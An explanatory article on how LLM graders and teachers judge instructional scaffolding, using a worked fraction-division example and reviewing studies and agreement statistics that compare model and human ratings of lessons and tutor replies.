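# Visible structure and conceptual order: how AI graders and teachers judge instructional scaffolding

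## What is scaffolding, and how does a model grade it?

Scaffolding is support that lets a learner do what they cannot yet do alone. A good tutor fits it to the learner's current state and withdraws it as the learner improves. Psychologists began using the term in the 1970s, and for decades only people judged whether a lesson or a tutor scaffolded well. Language models now do some of that judging. A model grader, also called an LLM judge, is a language model prompted to score or compare pieces of work. Researchers use these graders to evaluate lessons, tutoring chatbots' replies and students' writing.

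Some people suspect that model graders reward visible structure, meaning features that a person could spot without understanding the content, such as numbering, headings, lists and signposting. Signposting is the use of phrases like "first", "next" and "in summary" to show where a text is going or has been. On this view, teachers give more weight to conceptual sequencing, which is the ordering of ideas so that each builds on ideas the learner already has.

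### One fact, explained twice

Why does dividing by one half double a number? Here are two invented answers. Version A runs as follows.

> In this explanation you will learn how to divide by one half.
>
> Step 1. First, write the number as a fraction: 3 = 3/1.
>
> Step 2. Next, turn the one half upside down, so that 1/2 becomes 2/1.
>
> Step 3. Then multiply: 3/1 × 2/1 = 6.
>
> Step 4. Finally, look at what the answer means. Dividing 3 by 1/2 means finding how many halves fit in 3. Each whole holds two halves, so six of them fit.
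>
> In summary, dividing by one half doubles a number.

Version B is a single paragraph.

> How many halves fit in 3? If you cut three loaves in half, each loaf gives two halves, so you get six. Dividing 3 by 1/2 means finding how many halves fit in 3, just as dividing 6 by 2 means finding how many twos fit in 6. Every whole holds two halves, so whatever number you start with, dividing by 1/2 is the same as multiplying by 2. Turning 1/2 upside down gives 2/1, which is 2, so people call this rule "invert and multiply".

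Both versions are correct and contain much the same facts. In Version A, a child flips a fraction at Step 2 before being told why, and learns what the division meant only after getting the answer. A child reading Version B is already familiar with what the rule describes when the rule appears.

Teaching materials that follow Version B's order are easy to find. University of Hawaii's *Dividing Fractions*, a textbook chapter for future elementary teachers, opens with how many groups of 3 there are in 18, moves to how many groups of 2/3 there are in 6 pies, and asks readers to pretend they have never heard of invert-and-multiply. The approach quickly gets harder. In 3/4 ÷ 1/3, the answer is no longer a whole number of groups, and readers have to cut rectangles into rows and columns to get 2¼. Tina Cardone, a high school mathematics teacher, defends the extra effort in *Reason Why When You Invert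 and Multiply* (2015). She argues that a student who forgets the rule can fall back on understanding, whereas a student who learned only a trick will guess. She illustrates this with one student's error and has no experiment to support it. Still, the gap in understanding does seem to be real, since Lamberg and Wiest's *Dividing fractions using an area model* cites earlier research in which most adults, including teachers, understood invert-and-multiply poorly.

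Official advice in the United States is broadly similar. *Developing Effective Fractions Instruction for Kindergarten Through 8th Grade* (2010), a What Works Clearinghouse guide by a panel of researchers and teachers, recommends helping students see why fraction procedures make sense. However, it explicitly recommends teaching understanding before the procedure only for a different rule, cross-multiplication in ratio problems.

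The worked pair is deliberately flawed as an experiment because Version A has both the numbering and the early rule, while Version B has neither. If a model grader preferred A, the result wouldn't show which feature was responsible. A researcher would need two more texts, one with numbered steps that start from the meaning and one in plain prose that starts from the rule. Texts of the first kind already exist. REL Midwest's *Developing effective fractions instruction for kindergarten through 8th grade* (2025), a summary of the same guide from a federally funded education laboratory, works through 1/2 ÷ 1/4 in three labelled steps: divide one ribbon into halves, divide an equal ribbon into fourths, then find how many fourths fit into a half. A grader that liked this text might be responding to its numbered steps or to its explanation of the meaning.

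### Help for a learner, and help built into a page

*The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) introduced the term "scaffolding" to psychology. In the study, an adult helped 30 children aged three to five build a pyramid from 21 interlocking blocks. According to *Scaffolding Analysis* (Sherin, Reiser and Edelson, 2004), the tutor let each child play for five minutes, showed how pairs of blocks fitted together, and then tried to help as little as possible, stepping in only when the child got into difficulty or stopped. Wood and colleagues wrote that scaffolding enables a child or novice to achieve something "beyond his unassisted efforts".

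The University of Delaware's *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)* lists six things a tutor does: win the child's interest, reduce the number of steps the child must manage, keep the child pursuing the goal, point out how the child's work differs from the ideal solution, control frustration, and demonstrate an idealised version of the act. On a printed page, a writer can reduce the steps and demonstrate the act, but cannot point out how the child's work differs from the ideal solution, because the writer never sees that work.

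Some theorists think this disqualifies the page as scaffolding altogether. Roy Pea was a doctoral student in Bruner's laboratory when the idea took shape. In *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, Pea (2004) treats scaffolding as a cycle in which the adult assesses what the child can do, adjusts the help, assesses again and eventually removes it. He calls support that never fades "distributed intelligence", a term that covers all the ordinary ways people get things done with tools and with each other.

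Researchers instead broadened the term, and Sherin and colleagues trace its spread from one-to-one tutoring to software and other designed materials. *Fading distributed scaffolds* (Martin, Dornfeld Tissenbaum and colleagues, 2018) borrows existing labels for the two senses, "hard" for support that a designer plans in advance and "soft" for what a teacher does on the spot. The researchers wrote a printed science journal with hard support that decreased over a unit. Early experiments came with ready-made responses to choose from, and later ones left students to write their own, but the support decreased at the same rate for everybody. Performance held up throughout in the class of a teacher who kept checking what students understood and added help where they needed it. It fell significantly in the other class, where the teacher mostly supplied more of the same static support. The study had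 only two teachers, so other differences between the classes could explain the result, but the pattern is what Pea's account would predict.

On the strict definition, neither Version A nor Version B is scaffolding, because each is written for an assumed typical reader. Version B suits a child who is secure about 6 ÷ 2 but has never divided by a fraction. A child who grasped the idea last month and has only forgotten the procedure might do better with Version A. Sherin and colleagues treat scaffolding as the result of comparing an assisted situation with an unassisted one, on a dimension of performance that the analyst has to name. Both versions help compared with a bare exercise, but which helps more depends on the reader and on whether "performance" means getting 6 or being able to say why. A model or teacher asked to rate Version A's scaffolding therefore has to decide on the reader, the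 unassisted comparison and the measure of performance.

Visible structure can also help students learn. Martin and colleagues describe "structuring", breaking a complex task into the steps needed to complete it, as one way materials support learning. In assessment, a construct is the quality an assessor sets out to measure, and a feature is construct-irrelevant if it changes the score without being part of that quality. Numbering that helps a child keep their place in a long procedure is arguably part of good scaffolding, but it becomes construct-irrelevant when it raises the score without helping the reader.

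### From rubric to score

A model grader starts from a rubric, a written list of criteria, usually with a description of each score level. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. A holistic rubric gives one overall verdict. An analytic rubric scores dimensions such as accuracy, clarity and sequence separately. An atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no items. The choice of rubric can determine the result before any model is involved. On the item "Does the text explain what the division means before it states the rule?", Version B passes and Version A fails. If the item were instead "Does the text break the procedure into clear steps?", Version A would probably pass and Version B would fail.

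Next, someone puts the rubric into a prompt, together with instructions, any background the grader needs and often a few examples with their correct scores. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) publish their prompt in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*. To study whether students respond to scaffolding from tutors and chatbots, they had GPT-5-mini score 9,490 conversations turn by turn. For each turn, the model received the conversation so far, the exchange to score and a rubric with five signals, drawn from what four existing benchmarks have in common. A tutor scores well by withholding the answer, addressing the student's specific mistake, asking a guiding question, keeping hints minimal and avoiding generic filler. Scores range from 1 for direct telling to 5 for withholding the answer entirely and leaving the thinking to the student.

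In one of the prompt's examples, a student has misread a problem about a boy called Maxwell, who will be twice his sister's age in two years. The tutor earns a 5 for replying only with a question, which asks at what point in time Maxwell will be twice his sister's age. In another example, a tutor earns a 2 for telling a student that 14 × 1 does not equal 15, that only 15 × 1 does, and that the student should redo the problem. Neagu and colleagues also warn in the prompt that length, fluency, formatting and an authoritative tone "are not evidence of scaffolding", so the designers of at least one grader saw the risk of rewarding form and tried to prevent it.

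Both versions of the fraction explanation would score poorly on this rubric because they give the answer away. Version B opens with a question but answers it two sentences later. The rubric is meant for dialogue, so it penalizes giving answers, which an explanation is supposed to do.

Many graders also write a rationale, a few sentences of reasoning about the work. A language model generates text piece by piece, basing each piece on the text so far, so a rationale can influence the score only if it comes before the score. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues build their whole method on writing before labelling. They had experienced mathematics teachers pick out important moments in real tutoring sessions and describe in their own words the situation, the tutor's action and the result. Their grader, a Claude model, writes a description with the same three parts. Further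 prompts split it into short statements, such as "The tutor asks the student to explain why the answer is correct", and turn those into yes-or-no labels. The labels record whether the tutor scaffolded, pushed the student towards harder thinking, or over-scaffolded, which means making the task easier than the situation called for.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two sets of descriptions and noticed that the teachers picked out what was notable about the moment, while the models tended to recap it turn by turn, even when told to stay general. In one long division example, the teachers described guiding questions and smaller steps, but the model went through what to subtract, bring down and divide next. This is an informal observation about how models describe teaching, not direct evidence of how they score it, but it is consistent with models sticking closer to the surface of a lesson than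 teachers do.

A grader can give a single piece of work a number, which is called single scoring, or pick the better of two pieces, which is called pairwise comparison. In pairwise comparison, careful researchers run each pair in both orders in case position affects the choice. Single scores can also be turned into preferences afterwards, though pairs can tie. Neagu and colleagues checked their grader on 550 pairs of tutor replies that people had already labelled as good and poor scaffolding. It scored the good reply higher in 516 pairs, tied in 32 and reversed the order in 2. If Versions A and B both received a 4, a direct comparison might still show a preference.

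### What an agreement figure means

Researchers usually test a model grader by comparing its scores with people's and reporting an agreement statistic. The simplest is the percentage of cases on which two raters agree, but it overstates how well they agree when one verdict is much more common than the other.

Suppose that a teacher and a model grader each sort ten explanations into good and poor. Both approve the same seven and reject the same one, and they split over the last two, one each way. They agree on eight out of ten. But each of them approved eight, and two raters who approved eight in ten at random would still agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 for joint approvals, plus 0.2 × 0.2 for joint rejections). Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that the raters actually covered:

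kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If each rater had approved five of the ten and they had still agreed on eight, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.60. The same raw agreement can therefore produce quite different kappas, depending on how lopsided the verdicts are. For this reason, some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, a related measure that estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.71 for the lopsided example. Neagu and colleagues used AC1 when two people reviewed the grader's scores for a second quality, how far students took up the tutor's help, in 282 conversations, and it came to 0.580. That figure measures how consistently the two reviewers endorsed or rejected existing scores, which is easier to agree on than scores given from scratch.

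Krippendorff's alpha works on a similar principle. It is 1 minus the ratio of the disagreement observed to the disagreement expected by chance. It copes with any number of raters and with missing scores, and it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. (Weighted forms of kappa do this last part too.)

Rank correlation, most often Spearman's, measures only how closely two raters agree on the order of the work, from −1 for exactly reversed to 1 for identical. If a teacher gives four lessons 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the rank correlation is 1 even though the two disagree on every score. Rank correlation may be good enough for choosing the best of several lessons, but it isn't enough for deciding whether a lesson passes.

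We can't tell from these numbers why two raters agree. If most well-sequenced lessons also have numbered steps, a grader that only counted steps would match teachers fairly well, but it would misjudge a well-sequenced lesson written in plain prose. Agreement is only one part of validity, which is how far the evidence supports a particular use of a score. Teachers also don't always agree with each other. When several teachers in Zhang and colleagues' study commented on whether a moment called for scaffolding, they were unanimous 68% of the time.

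### Lessons, tutor replies and student work

The evidence about model graders comes from three kinds of material, and a finding about one need not hold for another.

Teaching materials, such as the two fraction explanations, are fixed texts for readers the author has not met. The grader judges whether the text would help someone learn. Both the layout and the order of ideas may help a reader do so.

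With tutor replies, the grader can see what the learner has typed or said, and the same reply can be right at one moment and wrong at another. One teacher in Zhang and colleagues' study described a student who had said they could manage a new problem without help, but the tutor still led them through every step with guiding questions. The teacher called this over-scaffolding because it took away the student's chance to make sense of the work and the tutor's chance to find out what the student understood. The questions may have been fine as technique, and a grader that looked only for steps and questions would have approved the reply.

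Student work, unlike a lesson, is evidence of what its writer knows, and nobody needs to learn from it. A student who writes "flip the half and multiply, so 6" has shown that they can use the procedure, but the marker can't tell whether they understand why it works. Version A puts the explanation after the rule, which is a weakness in a lesson but would hardly matter in an exam answer, where the marker wants to know whether the student understands. So if a model grader turned out to over-reward length or tidy paragraphs in essays, that would be a reason to test whether it does the same with lessons, but it wouldn't show that it does.

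### The claim in three parts

The suspicion about model graders is really three claims, and each calls for its own evidence.

1. Model graders and teachers disagree about which work is better scaffolded, by more than teachers disagree among themselves.
2. Model graders respond more strongly than teachers do to visible structure when the content stays the same.
3. Teachers respond more strongly than model graders do to conceptual sequencing when the form stays the same.

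Any one of these could be true without the others. Models and teachers might disagree because models grade leniently or miss mathematical errors, not because of numbering. Both might favor numbered steps equally, in which case replacing the model with a teacher would not remove the bias. Teachers might say they value the order of ideas but base their marks on something else, such as whether the explanation is correct.

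Comparing teachers' and models' scores on the same work provides evidence about the claim that they disagree. Testing the other two claims requires an experiment that changes only the form, or only the order, and measures the effect on scores. In a full test, both teachers and model graders would score all four versions of the fraction explanation, and of many other explanations like it. No published study appears to have done this, so the evidence for or against the claim is indirect for now.

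## What do teachers weigh when they judge an explanation?

The claim that teachers respond to conceptual sequencing is hard to test if "a good order" means whatever order a particular teacher likes. A more precise definition is an order in which each idea comes after the ideas a reader needs to understand it.

### Drawing the order of ideas

The two fraction explanations share four main ideas:

- **Meaning:** dividing 3 by 1/2 means finding how many halves fit in 3.
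- **Halves:** each whole holds two halves.
- **Doubling:** dividing by 1/2 gives the same answer as multiplying by 2.
- **Rule:** to divide by 1/2, turn it upside down and multiply.

In a directed graph of these ideas, an arrow runs from one idea to another when a reader needs the first to understand the second. Doubling depends on meaning and halves, because the reader has to know that the question is how many halves fit and that two fit in each whole. The rule depends on doubling, because 1/2 turned upside down is 2/1, or 2.

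```
meaning ──┐
          ├──> doubling ──> rule
halves  ──┘
```

An order is sound if every idea comes after all the ideas it depends on, directly or through other ideas. A violation is a pair of ideas in the wrong order. This graph has five pairs to check.

| Needed first | Rests on it | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Doubling | in order | in order |
| Halves | Doubling | in order | in order |
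| Meaning | Rule | reversed | in order |
| Halves | Rule | reversed | in order |
| Doubling | Rule | reversed | in order |

Version A has three violations because it applies the rule in Steps 2 and 3, explains meaning and halves in Step 4, and introduces doubling only in its closing line. Version B has none. Someone who counted only the arrows, not the indirect dependencies, would find one violation in Version A, so totals from different studies would be comparable only if the researchers counted the same way. Under either count, moving Step 4 and the closing line to the top would make Version A sound, and it could keep its numbering.

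The arrows also depend on the explanation's purpose. A child can turn a fraction upside down and multiply without knowing why it works. If the goal is only to get 6, the rule depends on knowing how to write 3 as 3/1 and how to multiply fractions, not on doubling, so Version A is sound by that graph. *What beliefs do chemistry teachers have about instructional explanations?* (Fichtner and Groß, 2025) separates "How" explanations, which teach procedures, from "Why" explanations, which give causes, and notes that the types often build on each other. Two teachers could therefore disagree about Version A because only one of them wants it to teach the child why the procedure works.

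This way of analysing a task goes back to the American psychologist Robert Gagné, who developed "learning hierarchies" in the 1960s. Gagné started from a final task and asked what a learner would already have to be able to do to learn it from instructions alone. He then asked the same question about each answer until he reached skills the learners already had. Each entry was a skill that could be tested, so the hierarchy could be tested too. If it was right, hardly anyone would pass a higher skill while failing one beneath it. Nobody has tested the fraction graph above in this way, and it is only a reasonable guess about what depends on what.

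### The same order for different learners

Gagné's questioning stops at what the learner can already do, which differs from learner to learner. An order is sound for a particular reader if each idea depends only on ideas that came earlier in the text or that the reader already had. Version A's order is sound for a child who understood the idea last month and has forgotten only the procedure.

Version B can fail some children too. It compares 3 ÷ 1/2 with finding how many twos fit in 6, but some children know 6 ÷ 2 only as sharing six things between two people, and sharing three loaves between half a person makes no sense. Those children need to learn that division can also mean counting groups before the comparison can help them.

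To foresee problems like this, a teacher needs what the education researcher Lee Shulman named "pedagogical content knowledge" in the 1980s. It includes knowing which examples make a topic understandable, what makes the topic hard, and which misconceptions students tend to bring. Knowing the mathematics isn't enough, because anyone who already has all four ideas can read Version A without difficulty. To find its violations, teachers and model graders alike have to imagine reading it without those ideas.

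Some rubrics now include fit to the learner. *EduEVAL-DB* (2026), a dataset for evaluating explanations in schools, includes a five-part rubric of "pedagogical risk". One risk is that an explanation falls outside the student's zone of proximal development, the range of things a learner can do with help but not yet alone. Such an explanation fails even if it is accurate. The example given is university-level syntax for a fourth-grader, which is a problem of language. An explanation in simple words could also fail if it relied on an idea the child had never met.

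### What teachers say they value

Researchers who ask teachers directly have so far learned little about sequence. Before interviewing 13 German chemistry teachers, Fichtner and Groß drew six features of a good explanation from earlier research: accurate subject matter, clear language, structural organization, visual and verbal aids, fit to the students, and good delivery. The order of ideas falls partly under organization, which requires a logical and coherent structure, and partly under fit to the students, which includes their prior knowledge. Using this list, one rater could give Version A full marks for organization because its steps are tidy, while another could mark it down because the reason comes last.

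The chemistry teachers considered explanations essential because chemistry is so abstract, but they worried that listening to them makes students passive. A teacher with that worry might object to both fraction texts because neither leaves the child anything to work out.

A much larger survey has a similar gap. In *The evolving definition of quality*, Garay Abad and Hattie asked 2,102 teachers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland what makes teaching materials good. None of the 26 rating items concerns the order of ideas, so the survey can't show whether teachers care about sequence. The closest item covers clear organization and structure, but ties them to how easily a teacher can use the material in class. More experienced teachers gave somewhat more weight to ease of use and support for different learning needs, while those with two to five years of experience gave more weight to stimulating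 content and compliance with the curriculum. These differences were mostly small. All the respondents used eduki, an online marketplace for teaching materials where Garay Abad works.

### What raters reward in a tutor's reply

Judgements of real replies are more informative than lists of values, although none of the following studies measured the order of ideas. Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025), in *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, analysed 2,444 replies from expert tutors, novice tutors and seven language models to students' mistakes in 296 mathematics dialogues. Human raters had already scored each reply from 0 to 2 on each of four criteria: whether it identified the mistake, said where it was, offered guidance, and made clear what the student should do next. The study measured quality as the sum of the four scores.

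Expert tutors scored above the average for the same student mistake, and novices scored well below it. The larger models came close to the experts. Abdulsalam and Aroyehun looked for features that went with a high score by comparing replies within each dialogue, so that the problem's difficulty couldn't distort the result. A positive coefficient in the table means that replies with more of a feature tended to score higher, with the other features held constant.

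| Feature of the reply | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | 0.649 |
| Pressing the student for accuracy | 0.586 |
| Restating what the student said | 0.346 |
| Pressing the student for reasoning | 0.209 |
| Readability | 0.082 (not significant) |
| Length | 0.066 (not significant) |
| Politeness | −0.160 |
| Language of intention, control and action | −0.693 |

A question such as "Why are you adding 10mph?" presses for reasoning. The models pressed for reasoning and accuracy less than expert tutors did, and their replies were longer and more polite. These raters did not rate replies higher for length alone, which is some evidence that people can disregard it.

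The result for accuracy is weaker than it looks. Two of the four rating questions are about the student's mistake, so a reply that challenges a wrong answer already does part of what the score measures. The software that detected pressing for accuracy also performed poorly. When Abdulsalam and Aroyehun checked it by hand on the replies it had rated highest and lowest, it scored 0.614 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also don't describe the raters as teachers. A reply of a sentence or two leaves little room for ideas to come in the wrong order.

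Zhang and colleagues did use teachers as annotators. All 27 had taught mathematics for more than three years, and 14 for more than ten. They marked 1,536 moments in one-to-one sessions with children in grades 2 to 7 when the tutor supported or challenged the student, or should have done. By majority vote, they judged that 738 of these moments called for support and 260 for more challenge.

The published examples of the teachers' reasons are nearly all about what the student knew. Teachers thought a moment called for support because the student had a misconception, was struggling to add fractions, or had reached the right answer through confused reasoning. They thought it called for challenge because the student kept getting questions right or had just had help with a similar problem. They were judging which ideas the student already had, which also determines whether an explanation's order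 is sound for a particular reader. However, the researchers had asked them to look for moments suited to support or challenge, so they were likely to give reasons about the student. They might have given different reasons if they had been comparing two written explanations. They were unanimous about the need for challenge 63% of the time, slightly less often than about the need for support.

One teacher's comment comes close to a complaint about sequence. A student had to decide which number lines showed 432 − 175. The tutor broke the question into chunks, having the student do the subtraction first and then going through the answer choices one at a time. The teacher liked that the student subtracted first but thought the tutor then did most of the thinking. The teacher also noticed that many of the number lines showed subtraction as adding up from the smaller number, and that the tutor never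 said this was a way to subtract. This is only one comment, but it shows that a teacher can approve of clearly visible steps and still notice that an idea they all depended on is missing.

Zhang and colleagues then had seven language models take over as tutor at 520 of the marked moments, split evenly between the two kinds, with another model playing the student. When the prompt just asked for great tutoring, the models gave suitable challenge at 2% to 22% of the moments that called for it. When the prompt spelled out the trade-off between support and challenge, they did so at 40% to 83%. The original human tutors did so at 18%. Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026), a summary from the research institute that led the work, cautions that this doesn't show models outperforming teachers, because the annotators had looked for moments when the tutoring could have gone better. With the simpler prompt, guiding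 questions made up 16% to 23% of the models' moves, compared with 10% of the human tutors'.

These figures describe models as tutors, but they also depend on the accuracy of the grader, Claude Opus 4.8. On transcripts set aside for testing, it was much better at recognizing support, where a tutor helped the student, than challenge, where a tutor asked more of the student. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.93 for support and 0.64 for challenge.

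### When teachers prefer the model's answer

In two blind comparisons, teachers preferred explanations written by models to those written by other teachers. We might expect the reverse if teachers cared mainly about fitting ideas to a learner and models mainly produced well-formed text.

For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 US professors who taught contract law from the same casebook. The professors supplied questions that students ask after class, and the researchers selected 40. One was whether a contract exists if a seller offers a signed poster for $20 but insists that the buyer accept in 100-foot sky-writing, and the buyer accepts by telegram instead. Each professor wrote short answers to ten questions written by other people, and two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40. The professors then made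 2,918 comparisons between pairs of unlabelled answers, each time choosing the one they would rather give a student.

Judges preferred the models' answers to the professors' in 75.33% of comparisons. All 16 judges preferred the models overall, and the judge who favored them least did so in 56% of cases. On average, judges flagged 12.06% of the professors' answers as harmful to learning, compared with 3.53% of the models'.

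Salinas and colleagues tested whether style explained the preference. They measured seven features of each answer from its wording and syntax alone and used the differences between paired answers to predict which one won. Three features mattered, and length had the largest effect. An answer one standard deviation longer than the other in its pair had nearly twice the odds of winning, other things equal (a coefficient of 0.634). Answers that were easier to read did worse (−0.262), and so did answers with more question marks and scaffolding phrases (−0.371). Structural organization made no detectable difference (−0.006).

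The result for length suggests that people, like machines, can favor longer text. But a longer answer can also contain more law, and the study can't separate the two effects. The measured features also don't explain the whole preference for the models' answers. The models won more often than the features predicted, and the gap was widest where the features predicted the fewest wins. Something else about the answers appealed to the professors, possibly their accuracy, completeness, or order of argument, which the study didn't measure.

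The result for structural organization is weaker evidence than it seems, because the answers had little visible structure to reward. The researchers told the models to avoid bullet points and to keep most answers between 50 and 108 words, and they standardized the formatting of every answer before the judging. The study therefore doesn't show how professors would react to numbered steps. The professors might also have written better answers with more time, since their instructions asked for concise answers that took no more than about three minutes each, preferably without research.

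The study also included a model grader, Llama-4 Maverick, which was prompted to weigh legal accuracy, clarity and usefulness to a novice when judging the same pairs of answers. It sided with the majority of the professors about as often as the professor who agreed best with the others did. So a model grader and expert teachers can agree closely about explanations, at least when the answers are short and uniformly formatted. The study's design couldn't show whether they would still agree if some answers had visible structure such as headings and numbered steps.

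*Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared human tutors with a GPT-4 tutor that ran inside a program designed to prevent mathematical mistakes. Both taught simulated students to solve word problems. The researchers recruited 35 people online who reported teaching experience, though nobody verified it, and showed them 210 pairs of conversations cut to five turns. Five annotators judged each pair. A vote for the model tutor added a point, a vote for the human subtracted one, and a tie counted as zero, so each pair scored between −5 and 5.

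For scaffolding, the average score was 0.55 in the model tutor's favor. This small lead was statistically significant, but the annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than expected by chance (kappa = 0.17). Three language models judged the same pairs and favored the model tutor far more heavily. Their scores correlated only weakly with the human scores, so people and models picked the same overall winner but often disagreed about which conversations it had won.

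The annotators' idea of scaffolding also differed from the tutors'. The human tutors had labelled the purpose of each reply as they wrote it, and some of those labels count as scaffolding. Excluding seven conversations with no such label, the more often a tutor intended to scaffold, the worse the annotators rated the scaffolding. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues don't know why. They also note that the tutors' messages contained typing errors and missing capitals, which may have made the messages seem less engaging. If so, people with teaching experience were responding to surface features as well.

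One pattern in the engagement scores suggests that the annotators valued building on what a student had already worked out. When part of the student's solution was right, the GPT-4 tutor said how far it was correct and continued from there, and its average engagement score was 1.42. When none of the solution matched one that the program had stored, the tutor ignored the student's work and started the problem again. The average then fell to −0.84, meaning the annotators found the human tutor more engaging. The annotators couldn't see the student's original solution, so starting again may have looked to them like a failure to listen. But the students in those conversations had also made less progress, and human tutors may be better at helping students who are completely lost. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to try both openings with the same student.

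## How closely do model graders agree with teachers about teaching quality?

The model grader in the contract law study agreed closely with the professors, but the three models that judged mathematics tutoring matched people's scores only weakly. Some of that difference probably comes from what the judges were asked. In the studies below, model graders match people best when they check a reply against one narrow, written criterion, and less well when they judge how useful a reply is or how demanding a teacher's questions are. None of the studies reports how well models and teachers agree about the order of ideas. Several of the graders, including GPT-4o, are older than the models people now use, so current models might do better.

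### One criterion at a time

Srinivasa, Che and colleagues (2025), in *TutorBench*, tested chatbots on 1,490 tutoring conversations in high school science, mathematics and computing. Subject experts with tutoring or professional experience in the field wrote the conversations and listed pass-or-fail criteria for a good reply to each. In one conversation, a student misunderstands how temperature affects the fur color of arctic foxes. The criteria require the tutor to correct this and steer the student towards other causes, such as day length. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each reply met each criterion.

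To check this grader, Srinivasa and colleagues collected three expert ratings for each of 2,475 criteria from 250 conversations. On average, an expert's agreement with the other two was 0.75, and the model's agreement with the experts was 0.78. They don't name the statistic, so these figures can't be compared with kappas from other studies. But both figures seem to use the same measure, so the model appears to have agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

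Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *L2-Bench*, used a similar method for teaching English as a second language. One of their 1,000 tasks asks for a 45-minute lesson for teenagers based on a particular text. The grader sees the task, the reply, one criterion and a reference answer that experts have reviewed, and it returns only "true" or "false". On 326 criteria that practitioners had also judged, its verdicts matched a two-thirds majority of the practitioners with a kappa of 0.746. (The appendix assigns that figure to a different model, DeepSeek V3.2, and gives 0.719 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the grader that Edgell and colleagues chose.)

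The practitioners agreed much less among themselves, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.362, although most had at least ten years of experience in education. Edgell and colleagues warn that the two numbers measure different things, so the gap does not by itself show that the model applies the criteria far better than the teachers do.

### Why a majority is easier to agree with

A majority vote cancels out some of the teachers' mistakes, so a competent judge will usually agree with it more often than with a single teacher. Suppose half of a large set of explanations are good and half are poor, and each teacher gets 80% of them right, independently of the others. Two teachers will agree on 68% of the explanations, either because both are right (0.8 × 0.8) or because both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2). A majority of three teachers will be right 89.6% of the time, compared with 80% for a single teacher.

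| Who is compared | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two teachers | 68% | 0.36 |
| A grader as accurate as a teacher, with a majority of three teachers | 74% | 0.48 |
| A teacher, with a majority of three that includes their own vote | 84% | 0.68 |
| A grader that is always right, with one teacher | 80% | 0.60 |
| A grader that is always right, with a majority of three teachers | 90% | 0.79 |

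A grader no more skilled than a teacher therefore gets a kappa of 0.48 against the majority, even though two teachers get only 0.36 with each other. A fairer test would compare both the model and one teacher with the majority of the other teachers.

The figures from Edgell and colleagues are well above 0.48, so their grader may be more consistent than a typical practitioner. The example is too simple to settle this, because real teachers often make the same mistakes and their verdicts rarely split evenly. The published figures imply that the more common verdict made up roughly 91% of the practitioners' ratings overall, but only about 77% in the sample used to test the grader. Alpha and kappa fall when verdicts are lopsided, which partly explains why the practitioners' figure is lower.

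Srinivasa and colleagues also compared their grader with a majority vote, but in a way that favors the human experts. On the most important criteria, the grader's F1 score against the majority was 0.82, and the best expert's was 0.91. Each expert's own vote counted towards the majority, which in the example above is enough to raise a teacher's agreement with the majority from 74% to 84%. The 0.91 is also the highest score among many experts, so it doesn't show how a typical expert did.

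Agreement among teachers isn't a strict ceiling on how well a model can do, although researchers often describe it as one. In the example, a grader that was always right would have a kappa of 0.60 with any one teacher, compared with 0.36 between teachers. Even this grader couldn't reach 1, because the teachers make mistakes. A low kappa for a model can therefore reflect inconsistency among the teachers as well as errors by the model.

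Models can be inconsistent too. When Edgell and colleagues ran several graders three times on the same 76 criteria, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with their chosen prompt gave identical verdicts every time. Kimi K2.5 changed its verdict on more than a quarter of the criteria under two of the four prompts. The most common cause was a reply that only just met or missed the criterion.

The example also assumes that every explanation has a correct verdict, but teachers may disagree because they want different things from a lesson. When practitioners checked the benchmark's reference answers, which experts had already reviewed, they judged that the answers met only 80.9% of the criteria. Some of the failures may be mistakes, and others may reflect differences of opinion about good teaching.

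### Warmth, usefulness and the amount of help

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, had GPT-4o score tutors' replies to children's mathematical mistakes from 0 to 10 for being useful, caring and human-sounding. To check the scores, the researchers recruited eight people (four undergraduates and four PhD students) who averaged almost three years' experience tutoring mathematics. Six of the eight rated each of 40 replies without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

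| Criterion | Reliability of the six tutors' average, in two sets of replies | Rank correlation between GPT-4o and that average |
|---|---|---|
| Caring | 0.81 and 0.78 | 0.787 |
| Usefulness | 0.82 and 0.82 | 0.541 |
| Human-sounding | 0.64 and 0.58 | 0.533 |

The tutors were less consistent about which replies sounded human, which may explain why GPT-4o matched them less well there. That explanation doesn't work for usefulness, because the tutors were as consistent about it as about caring. Usefulness is also the criterion closest to scaffolding, since Cho and colleagues defined a useful reply as one that helps students notice and correct their own mistake rather than giving them the answer.

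With only 40 replies, the difference could be partly chance. The approximate 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 0.28 to 0.73 for usefulness and from 0.63 to 0.88 for caring. If the difference is real, one possible reason is that caring shows in the wording. In another part of the study, novice tutors received written advice that GPT-4o had drawn from experts' conversations, and around 60% of their replies began with a remark such as "Great job" or "Good try". A grader can notice a phrase like that without doing any mathematics, but to judge usefulness it has to work out what the student misunderstood and whether the hint would help.

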